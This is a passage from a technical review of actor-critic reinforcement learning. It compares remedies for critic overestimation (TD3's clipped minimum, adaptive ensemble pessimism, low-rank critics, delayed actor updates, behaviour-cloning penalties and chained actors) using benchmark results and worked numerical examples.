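|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
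| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Without less frequent actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the targets | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the minimum only | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On Ant, the minimum accounts for most of TD3's advantage over retuned DDPG. Removing it from TD3 cut the score from 4,185 to 850, and adding it alone to retuned DDPG raised the score from 564 to 3,819. On Hopper, it helped much only in combination with TD3's other changes. Adding it alone to retuned DDPG raised the score from 1,062 to 1,134, but removing it from TD3 lowered the score by almost 1,500 points.

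On HalfCheetah, TD3 did slightly better without the minimum. The difference of 260 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 859 among the best scores of individual TD3 runs. But adding only the minimum to retuned DDPG lowered its score by almost 2,000 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Overestimation may do little damage on this task, or may even help the agent explore.

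These scores can't show how much of the benefit came from weakening the error loop, because the minimum also reduces overestimation that would occur with a fixed policy.

### The price of the minimum

The lower of two noisy estimates is too low on average if each estimate is right on average. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, calculated the effect for two critics with normally distributed errors. If the average errors ε₁ and ε₂ are about equal, the expected error of the lower estimate is

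(ε₁ + ε₂)/2 − √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / √(2π)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors and ρ is the correlation between them.

For example, suppose both critics overestimate by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If their errors are independent, taking the minimum lowers the average error by 5.6, leaving an underestimate of 0.6. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, it lowers the average error by only 1.8, so most of the overestimate remains. If the errors are independent but have a standard deviation of 20, it lowers the average error by 11.3, leaving an underestimate of 6.3. The size of the correction depends on how much the critics disagree, which need not match how much they overestimate.

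Bootstrapping then adds up whatever error remains at each step, so even a slight underestimate can become large.

Saglam and colleagues compared TD3's value estimates with discounted returns over a million training steps. The critics overestimated at first and later underestimated. On Ant the underestimation kept growing as the true values rose, while on Humanoid, Swimmer and BipedalWalker it levelled off. They attribute the underestimation to the agent meeting more varied rewards as it explores, which makes the estimates noisier. This cause is less certain than the bias itself, because rewards, true values and the policy all changed together.

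Underestimates usually don't last because the actor switches to actions with higher estimates. This protection is weaker when training uses the minimum of the critics' estimates, because that lowers the estimates for almost all actions. Lowering them all equally wouldn't change the slope that the actor follows. But critics tend to disagree more about unfamiliar actions, so the minimum lowers those estimates most. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes policy updates safer. Saglam and colleagues point out that it can also keep the agent away from good actions for a long time.

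Their remedy adds a third critic and uses min(max(Q₁, Q₂), Q₃) in the target. If the three critics have independent normal errors of the same size, this lowers the estimate on average by half as much as taking the minimum of two does. They report that it made the underestimation negligible. But the rule is fixed, and the right amount of pessimism may differ between tasks and change during training.

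### Adjusting the pessimism during training

Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, let the algorithm choose how pessimistic to be. They train several critics and combine them as

estimate = mean + m × disagreement

where the disagreement is the average difference between all pairs of critics. If two critics estimate 150 and 170, the mean is 160 and the disagreement is 20. Setting m to −0.5 gives 150, the same as taking the minimum. Setting it to 0 gives the mean, and a positive value gives an optimistic estimate. The algorithm uses one multiplier for the critics' targets and another for the estimate that the actor follows.

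After each round of critic training, the algorithm compares the targets in a batch with the actor's version of the estimates for the same states and actions. If most targets are higher, it slightly lowers the targets' multiplier and raises the actor's. If most are lower, it does the reverse. This should counteract a growing error, since the targets exceed the estimates during self-excitation. But the comparison doesn't involve actual returns, so neither multiplier would change if the estimates were steadily too high and the targets matched them.

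Werge and colleagues trained ten critics with 20 updates for each new step, and ran 300,000 steps on each of 14 tasks with ten seeds. Their method had the highest average return on ten of the tasks. The table shows four of the results alongside those of REDQ, which takes the lower estimate of two critics drawn at random from the ten, and of SAC using the lowest estimate from all ten critics.

| Task | Adaptive pessimism | REDQ | Lowest of ten |
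|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,744 | 4,828 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,661 | 8,678 | 5,425 |
| Humanoid | 5,376 | 5,404 | 5,341 |
| Hopper-stand | 935 | 109 | 0 |

Taking the lowest of ten estimates failed completely on several tasks. This rule is far more pessimistic than TD3's, which takes the lower of two. The lowest of ten independent normal estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, compared with 0.56 for the lower of two. REDQ's fixed rule nearly matched or slightly beat the adaptive method on most of the standard MuJoCo tasks, so avoiding extreme pessimism seems to matter more on those tasks than continuously adjusting the degree of pessimism.

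During training, the targets' multiplier soon became negative, while the actor's usually stayed near zero or became positive. Werge and colleagues take this as support for using separate multipliers. This pattern would make sense if optimism did the most harm in the targets. However, their rule always pushes the two multipliers in opposite directions, so some of the separation comes from the rule itself.

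The method's convergence proofs assume infinitely wide networks, and some of the results also assume that the critics' errors are independent. Werge and colleagues acknowledge that a shared replay buffer correlates the errors, so ten critics provide less information than ten independent ones would. If all ten overrate an action by the same amount, their disagreement is zero, and multiplying it by any factor can't correct the error.

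### Restricting how the critic can change

A remedy can also work on a single critic, by limiting how its estimates respond to training. Layer normalisation did this in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, instead restrict the changes that training can make to the weights. They freeze the critic's large weight matrices at their random starting values and add a trainable correction to each:

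W = W₀ + BA

W₀ stays fixed, and A and B are much smaller matrices. The number of rows in A, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 weights, but a rank-1 correction has only 512. The critic still uses the whole matrix to compute its estimates.

A toy experiment shows when limiting the critic's rank helps. An agent can move left or right along a chain of 15 states and earns a reward at the right-hand end. The critic has to evaluate a policy that always moves right, using 500 transitions from an agent that moved at random. When Zhuang and colleagues trained critics directly on the true values, the unrestricted critic was the most accurate. When they used bootstrapped targets instead, low-rank critics were more accurate, and rank 1 was best. This suggests that limiting the rank can help when the critic produces its own targets from data that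 doesn't match the policy it evaluates.

The policy in this toy experiment never changes, so the benefit doesn't depend on breaking the actor's part of the loop. A restricted critic may still weaken the loop by passing smaller errors to the actor, but the experiment doesn't test that.

On harder control tasks, Zhuang and colleagues restricted the critics to ranks of 96 and 128 in SAC and a fast variant of TD3. These critics achieved the best or competitive returns on most tasks. One of the improved algorithms averages two critics' estimates instead of taking the minimum, so the improvement doesn't depend on a pessimistic target.

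The researchers also measured how closely critics matched their own targets on stored transitions held out of training. On a dog-running task, the restricted critic had the lowest error and the highest return. On a humanoid walking task, it again had the highest return, but not the lowest error. Like other validation errors, this measure doesn't show whether the critic overrates the current actor's choices.

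### Slowing the actor and blurring its choices

TD3 makes two small changes that reduce the actor's influence on the critic. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its error before the actor responds. In the one-state model, halving the actor's speed only doubles the initial error needed for divergence. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a longer delay to reduce error further, but worried that the actor would train too little. TD3 also adds random noise to the action in each target, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a limit of 0.5 in either direction, so that the critic learns from the average value of nearby actions instead of a single one. The noise flattens narrow peaks in the critic's estimates, but it can't remove a broad slope like the one in the one-state model, because the errors at higher and lower torques cancel in the average.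 Removing either change lowered TD3's score on Hopper by about 900 points, although TD3 did slightly better on Walker2d without the delay.

A fixed delay gives the critic the same number of updates whether its error is large or small. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* tests an adaptive schedule, in which the critic trains until its average squared error on a batch falls below 0.001 or it has made 100 updates, and then the actor learns. The study analyses more than 33,000 experiments on a simulated pump at a water-treatment plant. The agent chooses three settings of a conventional controller, which then runs the pump for 55 seconds, and the reward reflects how closely the water flow followed its target. The threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03, on rewards that lie roughly between −1 and 0.

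The adaptive schedule beat every fixed schedule in all but one configuration, where the agent performed poorly under either. The worst fixed schedule gave the critic one update per step. When the actor made ten updates per step, results under this schedule varied 11 times as much between runs as under the adaptive one for actors with Gaussian action distributions, and five times as much for actors with beta distributions. Fixed schedules of 10 or 100 critic updates performed about as well as the adaptive schedule, so the main practical advantage of the adaptive schedule is that nobody has to find a suitable number of critic updates first.

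The pump task has no next state, so the value of a choice is its expected reward, and the critic learns it from observed rewards without bootstrapping. The instability therefore can't have come from errors fed back through the critic's targets. Two other results suggest that it came largely from the actor following an inaccurate critic. Larger critics reduced the variation between runs, and so did replacing part of the critic's estimate in the actor's update with the observed reward. Giving the observed reward a 30 per cent share recovered most of the lost performance. The actor still determined which data the critic received, so the two networks affected each other, but without the bootstrapping that lets an error build on itself.

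The threshold is less certain to work as well for Hopper. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* predicts similar benefits in tasks with states, but notes that the critic's measured error in those tasks is only a substitute for its true error. A critic could therefore pass the test while overestimating the value of the actor's actions. Waiting for the critic also has a drawback in tasks with sparse rewards, where a deadlock can begin once the critic has settled on the value of a poor policy.

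### Keeping the actor near the data

Since even a slow actor can end up far from the data, a behaviour penalty limits the distance itself, by making the actor pay for choosing actions unlike the stored ones. TD3+BC, a version of TD3 for offline training, adds such a penalty based on behaviour cloning. For a single torque, its actor maximises the average of

α Q(s, π(s))/C − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the stored action and C is the average size of the critic's estimates in the batch. A larger α gives the critic more influence. Choi and colleagues show that, for a fixed critic, the best action away from the torque limits satisfies

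π(s) = b(s) + (α/2) × slope of Q/C at π(s)

where b(s) is the average stored action in that state.

Suppose the stored torques average 0.3, the critic's estimates rise by 20 per unit of torque, and C is 150. With α = 2, the actor settles at 0.43. With α = 8, it settles at 0.83, past the overrated torque of 0.8 in the earlier Hopper example. The penalty keeps the actor closer to the stored torques whether the critic's higher estimates reflect a real improvement or an error.

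In the one-state model, all the stored actions are 0. With this penalty and a positive error, the actor settles where a(1 + a) = α/2, or at the limit of 1 if α is larger than 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error grows if the actor settles above 1/9, so it dies out when α is below about 0.25. For a discount factor of 0.99, α must be below about 0.02. The size of the initial error no longer matters, because dividing by C cancels it. Without that division, the actor would settle at αw/2, so a large enough error could overcome any fixed penalty. But the division also makes the actor follow a tiny error as strongly as a large one. The thresholds are probably too strict for real data, which contain a range of actions and train many weights.

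Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, give a more general account of how a critic's errors affect a policy near the data. They start from a pretrained policy, π_base, and tilt it towards high estimates. The probability of each action becomes proportional to

π_base(a | s) × exp(βQ(a))

where β controls the strength of the tilt. If the critic's error is never larger than ε, their lemma says that the resulting policy differs from the one the true values would produce by at most

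½(exp(2βε) − 1)

This difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions.

For instance, suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under π_base, but the critic overrates one by 1 and underrates the other by 1. With β = 0.1, the tilted policy chooses the overrated action 55 per cent of the time. This rises to 88 per cent with β = 1 and 99.8 per cent with β = 3, because the odds in favour of the overrated action grow exponentially with β, as exp(2β).

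Dong and colleagues describe the lemma as exponential amplification, but it gives only an upper bound. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once βε is above about 0.55. The lemma also treats the critic's error as given, so it covers how the error changes the policy but not how the new policy's choices affect the critic's targets and change the error in turn.

Tilting the pretrained policy only weakly toward actions the critic scores highly protects against a bad critic but makes little use of a good one, so no fixed strength suits both. Dong and colleagues therefore limit how far the policy may move from the pretrained one, measured by KL divergence, and adjust the strength of the tilt during training to stay within that limit. They apply this to flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps.

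On a simulated robot-arm task, the success rate of an earlier method with a fixed strength rose above 80 per cent and then fell to nearly zero, while the adaptive version stayed stable. The fixed-strength method's training loss rose above 10²⁰. A bounded difference between two policies can't explain a loss that large, so the failure probably also involved growing slopes in the critic or in the calculation that carries them back through the sampling steps. Across 50 offline tasks in the OGBench benchmark, the adaptive method succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the strongest alternative.

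### Taking the actor out of the targets

The most direct way to break the loop is to train the critic without using the actor's choices. One-step training and implicit Q-learning both do this. Implicit Q-learning uses the value of the better stored actions in its targets. The targets then don't change when the actor moves to an overrated action.

Choi and colleagues studied a partial separation, replacing TD3+BC's single actor with a chain of up to four. Training penalizes the first actor for moving away from the stored actions, the second for moving away from the first actor's actions, and so on. All are trained with the same critic, but only the first supplies actions for the critic's targets, and only the last controls the robot. The last actor can therefore move further from the data without bringing its own actions into the targets.

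The researchers set a total step budget T, equal to α/2 for ordinary TD3+BC, and divided it equally among the actors. A larger budget means weaker penalties. They tried 18 budgets from 0.05 to 40 on nine D4RL datasets, with four seeds each. The table gives average scores on the usual D4RL scale.

| Step budget | TD3+BC | Two actors | Three actors | Four actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 1.5) | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
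| Medium (above 1.5, up to 10) | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| Large (above 10, up to 40) | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

With small budgets, the number of actors made little difference. With medium budgets, TD3+BC averaged below 20 in 28 per cent of the combinations of dataset and budget, while four actors never did. With large budgets, TD3+BC averaged below 20 in 67 per cent of combinations, and four actors did so in 38 per cent.

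These averages overstate the chain's advantage over a well-tuned TD3+BC. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between small, medium and large budgets after seeing the results, and TD3+BC does best at a budget of 1.5, just below the medium range. In another comparison, they chose each method's best budget on two of the three robots and tested it on the third. The chain of four actors averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC 74.8. The chain scored 17.1 points higher than TD3+BC on Hopper and 2.8 higher on Walker2d, but 8.9 lower on HalfCheetah.

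Dividing the budget also changes the first actor. At a total budget of 4, each of the four actors has a budget of 1, so the critic's targets come from an actor as cautious as ordinary TD3+BC at a budget of 1. That alone could explain much of the improvement. In the medium range, the first actor scored 70.4 on its own, about 28 points more than TD3+BC. The later actors added about 9 points on average, but the 95 per cent interval for that gain runs from −5.4 to 23.6. For budgets from 12 to 20, the first and last actors scored almost the same.

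A further test tied the last three of the four actors to the first, instead of tying each to its predecessor. This made almost no difference on average, although tying each actor to its predecessor scored 24.9 points higher on the medium Hopper data and 32.8 points lower on the HalfCheetah expert data. The chain's average benefit therefore can't come only from the moving reference.

Choi and colleagues found the separation they intended. The chain's first actor chose actions closer to the stored ones than a TD3+BC actor with the same total budget did, while its last actor chose actions further away. They also measured how much the critic's target changed when the actor's choice replaced a stored next action. With the same critic for both methods, the change was typically 38 per cent smaller for the chain's first actor than for the TD3+BC actor. But a smaller change doesn't show that the targets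 were more accurate, and the researchers say they did not establish better critic accuracy for either method. Comparing the critics' estimates with actual returns would test accuracy more directly.

Chains of actors were also trained on critics from implicit Q-learning. None of these actors supplied actions for the critic's targets, so none could affect the critic. On one Hopper dataset, longer chains improved the score at some budgets. On the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, a single actor kept a high score at a budget of 1.5, while longer chains collapsed. Feedback into the critic can't explain those collapses. They probably happened because the later actors moved to actions that the critic overrated, although the scores don't rule out problems in training the actors themselves. Removing the actor from the critic's targets prevents it from amplifying errors through them, but the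 actor can still exploit errors that the critic already has.
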